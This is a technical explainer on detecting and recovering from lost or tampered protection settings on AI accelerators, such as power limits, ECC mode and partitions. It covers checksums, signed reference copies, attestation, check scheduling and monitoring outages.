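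Cora and colleagues' faster method checks the calculation directly. Their accelerator multiplies matrices with a grid of small arithmetic units, each holding one weight. To test a column, the accelerator feeds in a row of ones, so the column's output is the sum of its weights. Separate adders have already summed the same weights during loading. If a column holds 3, 5 and 2, both totals should be 10. A second pass with the opposite signs helps distinguish a temporary disturbance from a damaged circuit. The test adds three clock cycles to each matrix multiplication.

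This test has the same weakness as the TDA4VM library's stored registers, because its reference comes from the data it checks. If a weight was already wrong when it reached the grid, both totals include the error, so they match.

FPGA configuration memory is the closest well-studied analogue to a settings register, since it controls how the hardware behaves. But most of its bits define circuits rather than protections. A scrub that finds no errors shows only that the memory matches the file someone loaded. If that file sets the wrong temperature limit, scrubbing will preserve that limit.

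### Protecting the reference copy

The reference copy needs to survive whatever changes the setting. Each possible location has a drawback:

| Location | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The checking program's memory | Fast, no extra hardware | Lost at a restart, and a stray write can alter it |
| A file on the host | Survives restarts | An administrator or attacker on the host can alter it |
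| Non-volatile memory in the device | Hardware can check it continuously | Holds the maker's values, which may not suit the site |
| The management controller or another server | Survives a takeover of the host | Needs its own security and a connection to the checker |

A good arrangement for the imagined server would be a master copy on another server and a working copy on the host. The checker can then keep working during a network failure, as long as it can detect whether someone has altered the working copy.

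#### Why a CRC is not enough against an attacker

A CRC does not protect against deliberate changes, because anyone can calculate one. In the worked example, an attacker who changes the record from 500 W to 700 W can also replace the checksum 1001 with 1111, and the altered record will pass the check. A 32-bit CRC has the same weakness, because the attacker can calculate the matching checksum without having to guess it.

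A keyed code, also called a message authentication code, is computed from the data and a secret key. An attacker without the key cannot produce the right code for an altered record. But the checker needs the same key to verify the code, so an attacker who takes over the checker can forge new records.

A digital signature removes that problem by using two keys. The private key creates signatures, and the public key can only verify them. The checker needs only the public key, so the private key can stay on a separate machine.

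| Method | What a forger needs | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| CRC | Nothing secret | Accidental changes |
| Keyed code | The secret key, which the checker also holds | A checker on well-protected hardware |
| Digital signature | The private key, which can stay off the server | A reference copy on the host |

The public key needs protection too. If an attacker can replace it with their own, the checker will accept the attacker's signatures. None of these methods proves that a reading is true. If the signed record lists 500 W and the driver falsely reports 500 W, the check will pass.

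In attestation, the device itself measures its firmware or configuration and signs a report of the measurements. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the measurements for the ConnectX-8 network card, which include a cryptographic hash of the firmware configuration. A cryptographic hash is a long checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. NVIDIA publishes reference values for many of these measurements in a standard format called CoRIM.

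The published values don't cover every measurement. For its NVLink 6 chip, which connects GPUs, NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* lists two hashes of the hardware configuration. The reference file includes the general hash but not the one specific to each instance, so an operator who wants to check the second would have to record a trusted value for each chip. The report also includes the status of debug tokens, which may help the imagined server's engineer, who had no way to read the value for the "Debug lock" row of the inventory. Both examples are networking chips, so the engineer would still have to find out what the accelerators can attest.

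#### Approving a change

Administrators need to change settings from time to time, and a reference copy that is hard to update will soon be out of date. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, from the US standards agency, deals with a similar problem for firmware and its data. It aims to protect them against unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and recover from them. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* gives cryptographic authentication of updates as an example of protection. The same approach works for a reference copy:

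1. An engineer proposes the new value and names the devices, the reason and the start time.
2. A second person reviews the proposal and signs a new reference copy with a higher version number.
3. The checker verifies the signature and rejects any version older than the one it has.
4. A single authorised tool changes the setting and reads it back.
5. The log records the old and new values, both people and the version number.

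The version number prevents an attacker from reusing an old copy. A record from last month that allowed 700 W would still have a valid signature, so the checker would accept it unless it also compared versions. The checker has to store the latest version number where the attacker can't reset it.

Between steps 3 and 4, the new record doesn't match the old setting. The signed copy can specify a short period, such as two minutes, during which the checker accepts either value. Turning off the checker during maintenance is simpler, but people forget to turn it back on.

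Hardware references need a similar procedure. Texas Instruments' *Non-NVM Registers Which are Part of the Register CRC* (2022) is part of a guide to reprogramming the TPS6594-Q1 that also covers updating the register checksum and permanently locking the non-volatile memory. The checksum includes some registers that the non-volatile memory does not hold, and engineers have to restore these to their defaults because a test value left in one could make the new reference wrong. Permanent locking strongly protects against later tampering, but it also makes any configuration mistake permanent.

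### A fault that appears after the load-time check

An experiment on a small accelerator suggests that checking everything when a model or configuration loads is not enough. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, placed a coil near the chip of Intel's USB accelerator and fired single electromagnetic pulses at it. Such a pulse induces brief currents in the chip's wiring and can flip stored bits.

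They tested three image classifiers. In each trial, they loaded a model, classified a reference image to confirm that it had loaded correctly, and then measured accuracy on 512 images. They fired one pulse per trial, either one second before the 512-image run began, while the device was idle with the model loaded, or one second after. They ran 256 trials for each combination of model and timing.

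In the most relevant result, accuracy fell from a normal 71–78% to below 5% and stayed there until the team reloaded the model.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Collapse after a pulse during classification | Collapse after a pulse while idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72% | 61 of 256 (24%) | 47 of 256 (18%) |
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 79 of 256 (31%) | 68 of 256 (27%) |
| VGG-11 | 71% | 48 of 256 (19%) | 75 of 256 (29%) |

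The accelerator reported no error in these cases and kept returning answers. In other trials it hung or disconnected, which a watchdog can detect. Because the team discarded any trial where the reference image failed, all of these collapses followed a successful load-time check. A device can therefore pass a start-up check and still go wrong before its first job, and only a later check would reveal it.

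Kučerák and colleagues could not establish where the corruption was. They suggest it may have been in the model's weights, its compiled instructions, or configuration values such as scaling factors and the control words for memory transfers. Only corrupted configuration values would resemble a lost setting, and none of the three is a protection like a power limit or ECC. The experiment is therefore evidence that state loaded onto a device can change silently, and this might include settings.

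The percentages are also a poor guide to how often this happens in normal use, because the team had searched for a sensitive spot on the chip and then aimed at it. When they fired pulses at 2,750 random positions before classification, only three caused a clear collapse. They tested a single device and did not run an equally long series without pulses for comparison. Still, the results were stable where they repeated them. On two separate days, 10 of 64 pulses at another spot caused a collapse.

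Intel's software provides no way to read the weights back from the device, so the team recommends classifying reference images at regular intervals. They recorded the full outputs for 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12 of these, the model gave the same answer for every image. In the other 10, it was only partly broken and still agreed with the healthy model on about 23% of images. A single reference image would therefore miss roughly a quarter of the partial collapses. Three images would miss about 1% if the misses were independent, which nobody has shown. Comparing the raw output scores as well as the top answer would catch more.

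### Choosing how often to check

Checking more often shortens the time a device runs without a protection. Makers generally leave the interval to the user. One Texas Instruments safety manual, for example, lists the timing of periodic readback as "Application dependent".

Suppose a checker reads a setting every T seconds, and the setting is equally likely to be lost at any moment between two checks. A loss just before a check lasts almost no time before the next reading, and a loss just after one lasts almost T. The average is therefore T/2. The software then needs some time, d, to detect the mismatch and contain it, for example by stopping the affected job. This gives

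average exposure per loss = T/2 + d

The longest possible exposure is T + d. Both formulas apply to lasting losses, which stay in place until a check finds them.

For a fleet of accelerators, total daily exposure is the average multiplied by the number of losses per day. The table uses 10 losses a day across the fleet and 1.1 seconds to detect and contain each one. Both figures are assumptions, not measurements.

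| Check interval | Average exposure per loss | Longest exposure per loss | Fleet total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.6 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 16 device-seconds |
| 10 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 11.1 seconds | 61 device-seconds |
| 1 minute | 31.1 seconds | 61.1 seconds | About 5 device-minutes |
| 1 hour | About 30 minutes | About 1 hour | About 5 device-hours |

Checking every 10 seconds instead of every hour cuts total exposure by a factor of almost 300 but requires 360 times as many readings. Checking every second removes only another 45 device-seconds of exposure a day. Most of the remaining exposure then comes from the 1.1 seconds needed for detection and containment, so faster containment would help more than checking even more often.

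#### Comparing the interval with the hazard

An interval is safe only if the longest exposure, T + d, is shorter than the time a hazard takes to develop after the setting is lost. A fleet total is useful for comparing costs, but it doesn't show whether an interval meets this condition.

Suppose the imagined server's power supply can carry 5,600 W for 40 seconds before it shuts down. With a check every minute, exposure averages 31.1 seconds but can last up to 61.1 seconds, so some losses would shut down the server. The interval has to be under 38.9 seconds to keep every exposure under 40 seconds, and 10 seconds leaves a comfortable margin.

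How often a setting needs checking depends on how soon its loss could cause harm. With ECC off, an accidental bit flip might not occur for days, but an attacker can cause one much sooner. The GDDRHammer attack took about a minute after the initial search for weak spots, so an hourly check would leave time for many such attacks. A change of ECC mode takes effect only at a reboot, so the best time to check the current value is after every reboot, before the server accepts any jobs.

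The same idea applies to other losses with a known trigger. The power limit can disappear when the driver releases a GPU or after a reset, so the server should check it whenever the driver initialises a GPU, as well as every 10 seconds. The partitions need a check before each job starts. Checking immediately after every trigger nearly eliminates the T/2 term for those losses. The periodic check then covers causes nobody predicted.

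Some hazards develop too quickly for any software check to prevent. If a wrong voltage setting could damage a chip within a millisecond, a check that runs every second would usually find the error after the damage was done. Such settings need a lock bit, a continuous comparison in hardware, or a physical limit that no setting can override.

The assumption that losses occur at random moments can also fail. If a script raises the power limit every hour, just after an hourly check, each loss lasts nearly the full hour, about twice the average the formula gives. Slightly varying the time of each check prevents this alignment, but the checker can still miss a change that someone reverses between two readings.

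## Detecting changes made outside the watchdog's view

Even frequent checks against a signed reference copy can miss a change if someone reverses it between readings or if the software supplying the readings hides it.

The table shows how this could happen to the imagined server's 500 W power limit.

| What the software changes | Limit in force | Limit reported | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
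| The setting, for a few seconds | 700 W, then 500 W again | The true value | Passes if no reading falls within the change |
| The report | 500 W | 700 W | False alarm |
| Both | 700 W | 500 W | Passes |

The false alarm is less dangerous, but an attacker who causes enough of them may persuade the operators to turn the check off.

An engineer has four remedies, and they cover different writers:

| Remedy | Writers it covers | How it fails |
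|---|---|---|
| Prevent the write, with a lock bit or a single authorised writer | Software that uses the locked register, or everyone except the authorised writer | A reset clears the lock, or an attacker takes over the authorised writer |
| Record the write, in a hardware log or change counter | Software whose writes pass through the recording circuit | Bit flips leave no record, and a reset may erase it |
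| Read through an independent path | Host software, including a compromised driver | Faulty device firmware may send the same false value down both paths |
| Measure the physical effect | Any writer | The effect may appear only under heavy load |

### Preventing the write

To use a lock bit, trusted start-up software writes the intended value, reads it back and then sets the lock. If the imagined server's accelerators had a lock on the power limit, a later write of 700 W would fail, even from an administrator or a compromised driver. The engineer has to ask the maker which registers have a lock bit.

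Most locks last only until the next reset, so settings are unprotected until the start-up software locks them again. A program that can crash a GPU, as the GPUThor attack did, could do so repeatedly and try to change the settings after each reset, before they are locked. Host software can't do this if the device's own firmware sets the lock before accepting commands from the host.

Locking only the power limit may not be enough, because the chip compares the limit with a reading from its power sensor, which may have its own calibration settings. If a wrong calibration makes the sensor read 30% low, a chip drawing 700 W appears to draw 490 W, and the locked 500 W limit does not trigger. The engineer has to lock every register the protection depends on and check for an official way to unlock them, like the bit that reopens the settings of Texas Instruments' watchdog.

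Some settings have to change while the server is running, so they can't be locked. Device firmware could instead accept changes to them only from one authorised writer, such as the management controller, and host software would have to request changes through that writer. Alternatively, the firmware could accept only changes that carry a valid signature.

An operator can start by removing write access from programs that only need to read, especially monitoring tools, because a flaw in one can give outsiders access to the settings it monitors. AMD confirmed such a flaw in its Device Metrics Exporter, which publishes GPU readings. A remote attacker could change the GPU's configuration without logging in, because the exporter accepted connections on any network address. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0481* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity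 9.2 out of 10 but does not name the settings an attacker could change.

The flaw affects only the exporter's Debian package. AMD argues that firewalls and other network controls in modern data centres greatly reduce the practical risk. That is true of well-run sites, but many operators lack those controls, as shown by the exposed servers Lava found running NVIDIA's equivalent program.

### Changes that someone reverses between checks

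Suppose a program changes a setting for d seconds and then restores it, while a checker reads the setting every T seconds. If the change starts at a random point in the cycle, the time until the next check is equally likely to be anything between 0 and T. The checker catches the change only if this time is no longer than d, which has a probability of d/T. So for d below T,

chance of missing the change = 1 − d/T

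If a change lasts 2 seconds and the watchdog checks every 10 seconds, the chance of missing the change is 1 − 2/10, or 80%. A change that lasts 10 seconds or more always overlaps at least one check.

The harm from a 2-second change depends on the setting. The imagined server's power supply can carry the extra load for 40 seconds, so raising the power limit for 2 seconds would do no harm. Losing memory isolation for 2 seconds could be serious, because a program that copies 50 gigabytes a second could copy 100 gigabytes of another user's data.

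The formula does not apply to a writer that knows the schedule. It could turn off a protection one second after each check and restore it one second before the next. The protection would be off for 8 seconds out of every 10, and every check would pass.

Varying the interval between checks by up to a second is enough to counter a scheduled script, but it barely hinders an attacker who can observe the checks. After each check, the attacker still has at least 9 seconds before the next one.

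#### Random timing

A better schedule makes a check equally likely at every moment, regardless of when the last one happened. To get an average interval of 10 seconds, the checker can pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and wait −10 × ln(u) seconds. If u is 0.9, it waits about 1 second, and if u is 0.1, about 23 seconds.

If we divide the d seconds into very short steps of length s, each step has probability s/T of containing a check, where T is now the average interval between checks. The change is missed if none of the d/s steps contains a check. The probability of this is (1 − s/T)^(d/s), which approaches e^(−d/T) as the steps get shorter.

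| Length of change | Missed by checks every 10 seconds, change at a random time | Missed by checks every 10 seconds, writer knows the schedule | Missed by random checks averaging 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 80% | 100% | 82% |
| 5 seconds | 50% | 100% | 61% |
| 9 seconds | 10% | 100% | 41% |
| 10 seconds | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| 30 seconds | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Random checks are slightly worse than fixed ones at catching changes made by someone who doesn't know the schedule, but knowing how the schedule is designed doesn't help an attacker. An attacker who makes ten separate 2-second changes has a 14% chance of avoiding every random check, but would certainly avoid every check on a fixed schedule they knew.

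Random timing also does not guarantee a maximum interval between checks, which matters for hazards such as the overloaded power supply. The checker can run both schedules, which doubles the number of readings. The fixed checks then catch any change that lasts 10 seconds or more, and the random ones may catch shorter changes. The random numbers have to come from a secure generator, since an attacker who can predict them would know when the random checks happen.

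None of this helps if the attacker controls the driver that answers the readings, because a false answer works whenever the request arrives.

### Recording every write

A change counter can reveal that a setting was changed and then restored between checks. The hardware adds one to the counter whenever anything writes to the register, and the checker reads the counter along with the setting. Suppose the limit is 500 W and the counter is at 41. A program writes 700 W, which raises the counter to 42, and then restores 500 W, which raises it to 43. At the next check, the limit is correct but the counter has risen by two. If the change log shows no authorised writes, the checker raises an alarm.

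How long the change lasts no longer matters, but the write counter needs to be large enough. An 8-bit counter returns to its starting value after 256 writes, so an attacker could change a setting, restore it, and then hide those two writes with 254 harmless ones. At a microsecond per write, this would take a fraction of a millisecond. A 32-bit counter would take about 72 minutes to return to its starting value at that rate, and the checker would read it hundreds of times in that time. Hardware can also stop a counter at its maximum so that it never returns to zero.

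A reset may also return the counter to zero. The checker should raise an alarm at any unexplained fall, and it needs a separate record of resets in case the counter climbs back to its old value. Bit flips don't raise the counter because nothing writes to the register, so ordinary readback is still necessary.

An event log records more than a counter does, including the time of each write, its source and the new value, but it has limited space. If the log holds 16 entries and overwrites the oldest, an attacker can erase the record of an important change by making 16 trivial ones after it. A counter kept alongside the log would show that entries are missing.

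#### Change records in the SPDM standard

The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), a device security standard from the industry association DMTF, includes some of these functions. It defines how a device identifies itself and reports measurements of its firmware and configuration. In SPDM, a measurement is a value that describes part of the device's state, or a cryptographic hash of that value.

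A device that supports SPDM events can send a message when a measurement changes, although support for this particular event is optional. Events have consecutive numbers within a session, so a receiver that gets numbers 14, 15 and 17 can detect that 16 is missing. The device must also be able to report that it has lost events.

DMTF also defines a measurement that preserves the order of changes. It starts as a string of zeros, and at each update the device calculates

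new value = hash(old value followed by new data)

If a device kept a running hash of its power-limit settings, the sequence 500 W, 700 W, 500 W would produce a different final hash from a single entry of 500 W, so restoring the old setting would not restore the old hash. A checker would need a list of the changes to repeat the calculation and interpret the result. The hash would still have to be protected from resets, and the standard does not require makers to record settings this way.

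SPDM defines separate status bits for whether an intrusive debug mode is active now, has been active since the last reset, or has been active at any time since the device left manufacturing mode. If a technician opens the debug interface for two seconds and closes it, a device that supports all three bits will still report the access afterward. Support for each bit is optional, so an engineer has to check which ones a device reports.

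### Reading through an independent path

An out-of-band path is a route to the device that bypasses the host operating system and driver. If a compromised driver reports 500 W and the management controller reads 700 W over this path, the mismatch is enough to raise an alarm, even before anyone knows which reading is correct.

The two paths may not be independent, because a management controller might query the same GPU firmware that handles the driver's requests. Comparing the two readings would then expose a driver that returns false values, but not firmware that does. The engineer needs to trace each reading back to the register, just as the map of writers traces each write.

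#### Closing one path can close the other

Makers have good reasons to restrict direct access to hardware, but doing so can remove an independent way to read its state. NVIDIA's *Using MFT tools on Secured GPU Devices* describes one such restriction on MFT, a set of tools for examining and managing device firmware. If a GPU has secured firmware, the host cannot access the GPU directly over PCIe, the connection between the processor and its accelerators, so firmware queries must go through the NVIDIA driver.

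Closing direct access to the GPU makes sense as prevention, since that access would presumably help an attacker on the host. But it also stops a checking program on the host from comparing the driver's answer with one read directly from the GPU. If an attacker then takes over the driver, both the official tool and the checker depend on what that driver returns.

NVIDIA's note covers tools that run on the host, so a management controller's connection may still be open. An operator should ask the server's maker whether the controller has such a connection, which settings it can read, and whether it gets them from the hardware. The best path for monitoring would allow reading but block writing.

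#### Securing the management controller

Attackers can target a management controller itself. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware used in data centres and developed nine working exploits. NVIDIA warns that a compromised controller can give attackers hidden, lasting access to a whole fleet.

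The controller's readings are still useful despite those findings, because an attacker would have to compromise both the controller and the host driver to make their readings agree. The two should have separate passwords and update systems, since otherwise one stolen account could be enough to compromise both.

### How attestation works

Attestation provides a reading that host software can carry but cannot alter undetected. The process has five steps:

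1. **Measurement.** A protected part of the device reads or hashes its firmware and configuration.
2. **Fresh challenge.** The verifier, a program on another machine, sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. **Signature.** The device signs its measurements together with the random number, using a private key stored in the chip.
4. **Signature check.** The verifier uses the maker's certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine device. It then checks the signature and the random number.
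5. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the measurements with trusted reference values.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report, because the old signature will not match a new number. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists one result for this check and another for whether the measurements match.

In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes how a request for measurements travels on Hopper GPUs. It goes through NVML and the driver to a small processor inside the GPU, which returns a signed report of them. If the driver changed a number in the report, the signature check would fail. The driver could still block the report, so a missing report has to count as a failure.

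A request for a device's attestation report does not have to pass through the host. *SPDM Guide*, an unofficial tutorial, describes management controllers using SPDM to check GPUs, network cards and other components. However, researchers have used physical attacks to extract secret keys from protected systems and forge reports that pass verification.

#### A fresh signature on an old measurement

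A new random number proves that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be older. DMTF lets a device state whether it can recalculate all its measurements while running. If it cannot, it may return values calculated at its last reset.

Suppose such a device measures a setting correctly at 6 a.m. and someone changes the setting at 9 a.m. At noon, a verifier sends a fresh random number. The device signs the 6 a.m. measurement together with that number, and every step of the attestation passes.

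DMTF specifies that a verifier must reset some devices to get fresh measurements from them. The reset could replace a wrong power limit with the default, so the verifier would not learn what limit the device had been running under.

NVIDIA (2025) lists the SPDM functions that its network devices support. The list includes signing measurements, but not recalculating them on request or the commands for subscribing to change events. If the list is complete, an operator can't rely on these devices to reveal a change before the next reset.

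### Which settings attestation covers

The SPDM standard has measurement categories for firmware, hardware configuration, firmware configuration and debug mode. A device maker could report a power limit or ECC mode as part of the firmware configuration. But the maker decides what most measurements contain, so a device can support SPDM without measuring either setting.

If a device did measure ECC mode, SPDM could also reveal pending changes to it. When an update is waiting to take effect, a verifier can request the new value of a measurement. While ECC is still on, the verifier could then discover that it will be off after the next reboot.

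#### NVIDIA GPUs

GPU attestation measurements include firmware, fixed hardware configuration, hardware state during start-up, and "Runtime / Dynamic States", according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service. The last group covers states and configurations during operation, but NVIDIA does not name any individual setting in it.

The verifier probably does not compare the power limit with a reference value. NVIDIA produces the reference values when it builds each version of the driver and the GPU's firmware, so they cannot contain the 500 W limit that an administrator chose later. If the verifier compared the power limit with a fixed value, attestation would fail at every site that used a different one. The same argument applies to MIG partitions, which also vary from site to site. ECC mode has only two values, so NVIDIA could in principle include it.

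An engineer can test whether a GPU's attestation report covers a setting by requesting a report on a spare machine, changing the setting and requesting another. If a measurement changes each time the setting does, and returns to its earlier value when the engineer restores the setting, the report probably covers it. If no measurement changes, either the report doesn't cover the setting or the GPU is returning an older measurement. In both cases the operator can't use attestation to monitor the setting.

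GPU attestation also leaves out much of the driver. The user in the forum thread had loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, and attestation still passed. Someone replied that the measurements include firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but that NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the part of the driver on the host. This is one user's experience, but the explanation fits how the system works, because the GPU has no obvious way to measure the host's software. A GPU can therefore pass attestation while a modified driver reports false settings.

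Checking the host separately can fill this gap. Intel describes using two independent verifiers, where its own service checks a protected virtual machine and NVIDIA's checks the GPU. The operator would have to make sure the virtual machine's measurements include the driver.

#### Network devices and Caliptra

Attestation on NVIDIA's network adapters covers at least one runtime setting, the status of debug tokens. These tokens authorise special firmware or support access. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*, their status is a readable 32-bit value, so a verifier can tell which type of token is present.

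Caliptra is an open-source design for a security block that chip makers can build into their products. The CHIPS Alliance, which publishes it, requires the surrounding chip to send Caliptra measurements of the code and configuration the chip boots. Caliptra stores these measurements and signs reports about them. Another feature checks firmware images against a signed list. Both protect a chip's state at startup, but neither covers a power limit that an administrator changes hours later.

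| System | Start-up state covered | Runtime settings named |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM standard | Firmware, hardware and firmware configuration | Debug mode, if the device supports it |
| NVIDIA GPUs | Firmware, fixed configuration, initialisation state | None, only a general group for runtime states |
| NVIDIA ConnectX-8 | Firmware and configuration hashes | Debug tokens |
| Caliptra | Code and configuration that the chip boots | None in these requirements |

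For the imagined server, attestation can help protect the GPU firmware that enforces the power limit. The operator should assume that attestation does not protect the power limit itself, ECC mode or the MIG partitions unless the manufacturer confirms that it does.

#### When a healthy device fails

A comparison can fail without an attack. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently disable a faulty memory channel and continue to work normally. NVIDIA warns that this repair alters the hardware measurements, and that drivers before version r550.127.05 do not recognise the new values, so attestation fails.

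The operator should still investigate every failure, because an attacker would benefit if staff got used to dismissing them. If a technician has recorded a memory repair on that GPU and the driver is an affected version, that combination is a likely explanation, which the operator can test by updating the driver.

### Measuring the effect

A power meter between the supply and the accelerator does not depend on the GPU's registers, driver or firmware. If average power stays well above 500 W, the limit is not working as intended, regardless of what the software reports. The meter also catches the wrongly calibrated sensor that made a locked limit useless.

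The alarm needs some tolerance. A meter with a 2% error could read 510 W when the true power is 500 W, and short peaks above the limit are normal because the chip limits its average power. An engineer might therefore set the alarm to trigger when power exceeds 525 W on average over a longer period than the chip uses.

Each accelerator needs its own meter. Suppose one accelerator on the imagined server draws 700 W while the other seven draw 200 W each. The total is 2,100 W, far below the server's budget of 4,000 W, so a single meter for all eight would not show the fault. Each meter also has to be separate from the sensor the GPU uses to report its own power, or it will repeat that sensor's errors.

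The main weakness is that a light workload draws about the same power with or without the limit. The engineer can solve this by running a known heavy workload, such as a large matrix multiplication, and measuring the power once it settles. On the imagined server, it should settle near 500 W. If it reaches 700 W, the limit is no longer in force. A 5-second test every hour would take up 0.14% of the accelerator's time, but the setting could be wrong for almost an hour before the next test. An attacker who recognised the test could restore the limit while the test ran, so it should start at random times and resemble an ordinary job.

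Other settings need different measurements:

| Setting | Possible measurement | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fan speed | Separate temperature sensor near the heatsink | Temperature rises slowly, and only under load |
| Temperature threshold | Whether the chip slows down at the expected temperature | The test has to heat the chip |
| Memory isolation | Whether a test program can reach another partition's known data | Passing covers only the route tested |
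| ECC mode | Whether corrected errors appear in the counter | A healthy memory may have none to report for a long time |

A known-answer workload does not fill the gap for ECC, so ECC mode depends more on reliable readings than the power limit does.

### When the monitoring itself stops

An attacker who can't falsify a reading may still be able to block it. A 2026 flaw in NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter made this possible.

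NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter had diagnostic pages for profiling, which measures how a program uses time and memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) reports that anyone who could reach these pages could send many profiling requests at once without logging in. According to CERT.UG's security notice *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter*, the requests could use up the host's processor time, memory and capacity for open files until the exporter stopped responding or crashed. Operators would then lose its readings and the alerts that depended on them.

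Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that the exposed servers Lava found belonged to about 300 organisations, nearly half of them in the United States. NVIDIA has released a fix, and NixOS's *NIXPKGS-2026-2306* lists exporter versions up to 4.8.2 as affected.

There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw to hide a changed setting. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) recorded no known exploitation when the flaw became public, and its severity score rates the flaw as having no effect on data integrity.

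#### Why missing data has to raise an alarm

A common alarm rule is "alert if the power limit is above 500 W". If the exporter crashes, the rule has no value to test and may never trigger. A dashboard that keeps displaying the last value is worse, because it will show 500 W for hours after the readings stop. In both cases the operator can't tell a healthy server from an unmonitored one.

Each reading needs a timestamp, and the monitoring system needs a separate rule for late readings. That rule should run on a different machine from the exporter. CERT.UG notes that a long attack on the exporter can destabilise its host, which could also stop an alarm program running there.

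One missing reading may only be a network problem. If 1% of readings fail at random and the checker runs every 10 seconds, an alarm for every missing reading would produce about 86 false alarms a day for each accelerator. Waiting for three missing readings in a row would reduce this to about one every four months, as long as the failures are independent. Network faults often affect several readings in a row, so the actual number would be higher.

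The hazard limits how long the operator can wait. Suppose the power limit disappears just after a successful reading and the next three readings fail. The alarm comes after 30 seconds, and the 1.1 seconds assumed earlier for detection and containment brings the total to about 31 seconds, which is within the 40 seconds that the power supply can tolerate. Waiting for a fourth missing reading would bring the total to about 41 seconds, which is too long.

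A verifier should not skip devices that send no attestation report, because the missing report may indicate a problem. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v1.0* specifies that the firmware disables attestation if it finds that a reset interrupted an operation, because Caliptra's internal state may be corrupt.

When readings return after a gap, they show only the device's current settings. Someone could have turned off a protection and restored it while the exporter was down, and the missed-change formula would not apply because no checks took place. The operator should compare the change counters from before and after the gap, if the hardware has them, and look at any external power readings from that period. Without such records, the operator should log the settings during the gap as unknown.

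## Recovering the settings and deciding when to resume work

Recovering a lost setting takes several steps. When a check finds a wrong value, a program can often write the right one back within a second, but the cause may still be active, the write may have failed, and jobs may have run for some time without the protection. The order of the steps matters because some destroy information that others need.

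### The recovery sequence

1. Enter a safe state, a condition such as stopped work or reduced power in which the lost setting can do no harm.
2. Save the evidence, including the wrong value, the device's other settings, its logs and change counters, the list of running programs, and the time of the last good check.
3. Find out what changed the setting and stop it from doing so again.
4. Verify the reference copy's signature and version, then reload the intended value from it.
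5. Read the setting by a different path from the one that wrote it.
6. Run a known-answer test.
7. Resume work or quarantine the device.

Operators have to collect the evidence before reloading the settings, because the reload overwrites the wrong value, and that value can help identify the cause. On the imagined server, a power limit of 700 W suggests a return to the default, while 650 W suggests that someone chose it. If the device stores the limit in milliwatts, a reading of 516.384 W would suggest a bit flip, because 516,384 differs from 500,000 (500 W) by one binary digit.

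For step 5, if the recovery program wrote the limit through the driver, the management controller or a power meter can confirm it.

The known-answer test checks for other damage, since whatever changed the setting may also have corrupted the model. If the test fails, reloading the model is a sensible next step. In Kučerák and colleagues' tests on Intel's USB accelerator, reloading restored accuracy after every persistent collapse they observed.

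A device can resume work if both paths show the intended value, the test passes, and someone has found and removed the cause. If the cause is still unknown, the operator might allow low-risk jobs with more frequent checks. A second unexplained loss, or a disagreement between the two paths, is a good reason to quarantine the device, which means keeping it away from jobs without wiping it.

### Whether to stop work first

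Stopping work first is the right default, but reloading a power limit is often the quickest way to reach a safe state. A training job may need minutes to save its progress before it stops, and each accelerator can draw 700 W during that time. The hypothetical server's power supply can carry that load for only 40 seconds. A program can save the readings and rewrite the limits in about a second while the jobs continue.

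Stopping the jobs could make things worse. If the server has also lost persistence mode, ending the last job on a GPU clears its other volatile settings and some of the evidence.

Work has to stop before the settings are reloaded if the hardware can't accept the correct value while running, as with ECC mode and MIG mode. Stopping first is also better when every second adds to the harm, such as when one customer's program can read another's memory. It is also better when an attack is suspected, because an attacker who still has access can undo the reload.

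In some systems, stopping is itself hazardous. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of satellites that use AI to avoid collisions, where one flipped bit could cause a missed detection or a wrong manoeuvre. An accelerator that stops during a manoeuvre could be just as dangerous. Stopping a driver-assistance processor is also unsafe when the car is moving at speed. Engineers need to choose in advance a safe state that keeps some service running, such as handing control to a second processor while the vehicle slows down, because there will be no time to decide during a fault.

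### What each kind of reset clears

The table applies the lifetimes in the imagined server's inventory to six recovery actions. Other makers' devices may behave differently.

| Action | State it clears | Settings that may return to default |
|---|---|---|
| Register rewrite | One wrong value | None |
| Model reload | The model's weights, instructions and working memory | None, unless the reload closes the last program using the GPU |
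| Driver restart | The driver's working data | Power limit, application clocks, compute mode, persistence mode |
| Device reset | Most volatile state inside the accelerator | The same, plus lock bits and perhaps temperature thresholds |
| Host reboot | The operating system, drivers and all programs | The same as a driver restart, plus MIG partitions. Pending ECC and MIG modes take effect |
| Power cycle | Nearly all volatile state on the server | All volatile settings and lock bits |

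A host reboot does not always cut power to the accelerators, so it may not clear a fault that a power cycle would. Even a power cycle may leave the management controller running on standby power unless someone unplugs the server.

None of these resets corrects a wrong value in non-volatile memory, such as a stored ECC mode of "off". Deeper resets also erase more of the correct settings. Power-cycling the example server to correct one accelerator's power limit would return all eight limits to 700 W, so the server must not accept jobs until a start-up script has restored the intended limits and checked them.

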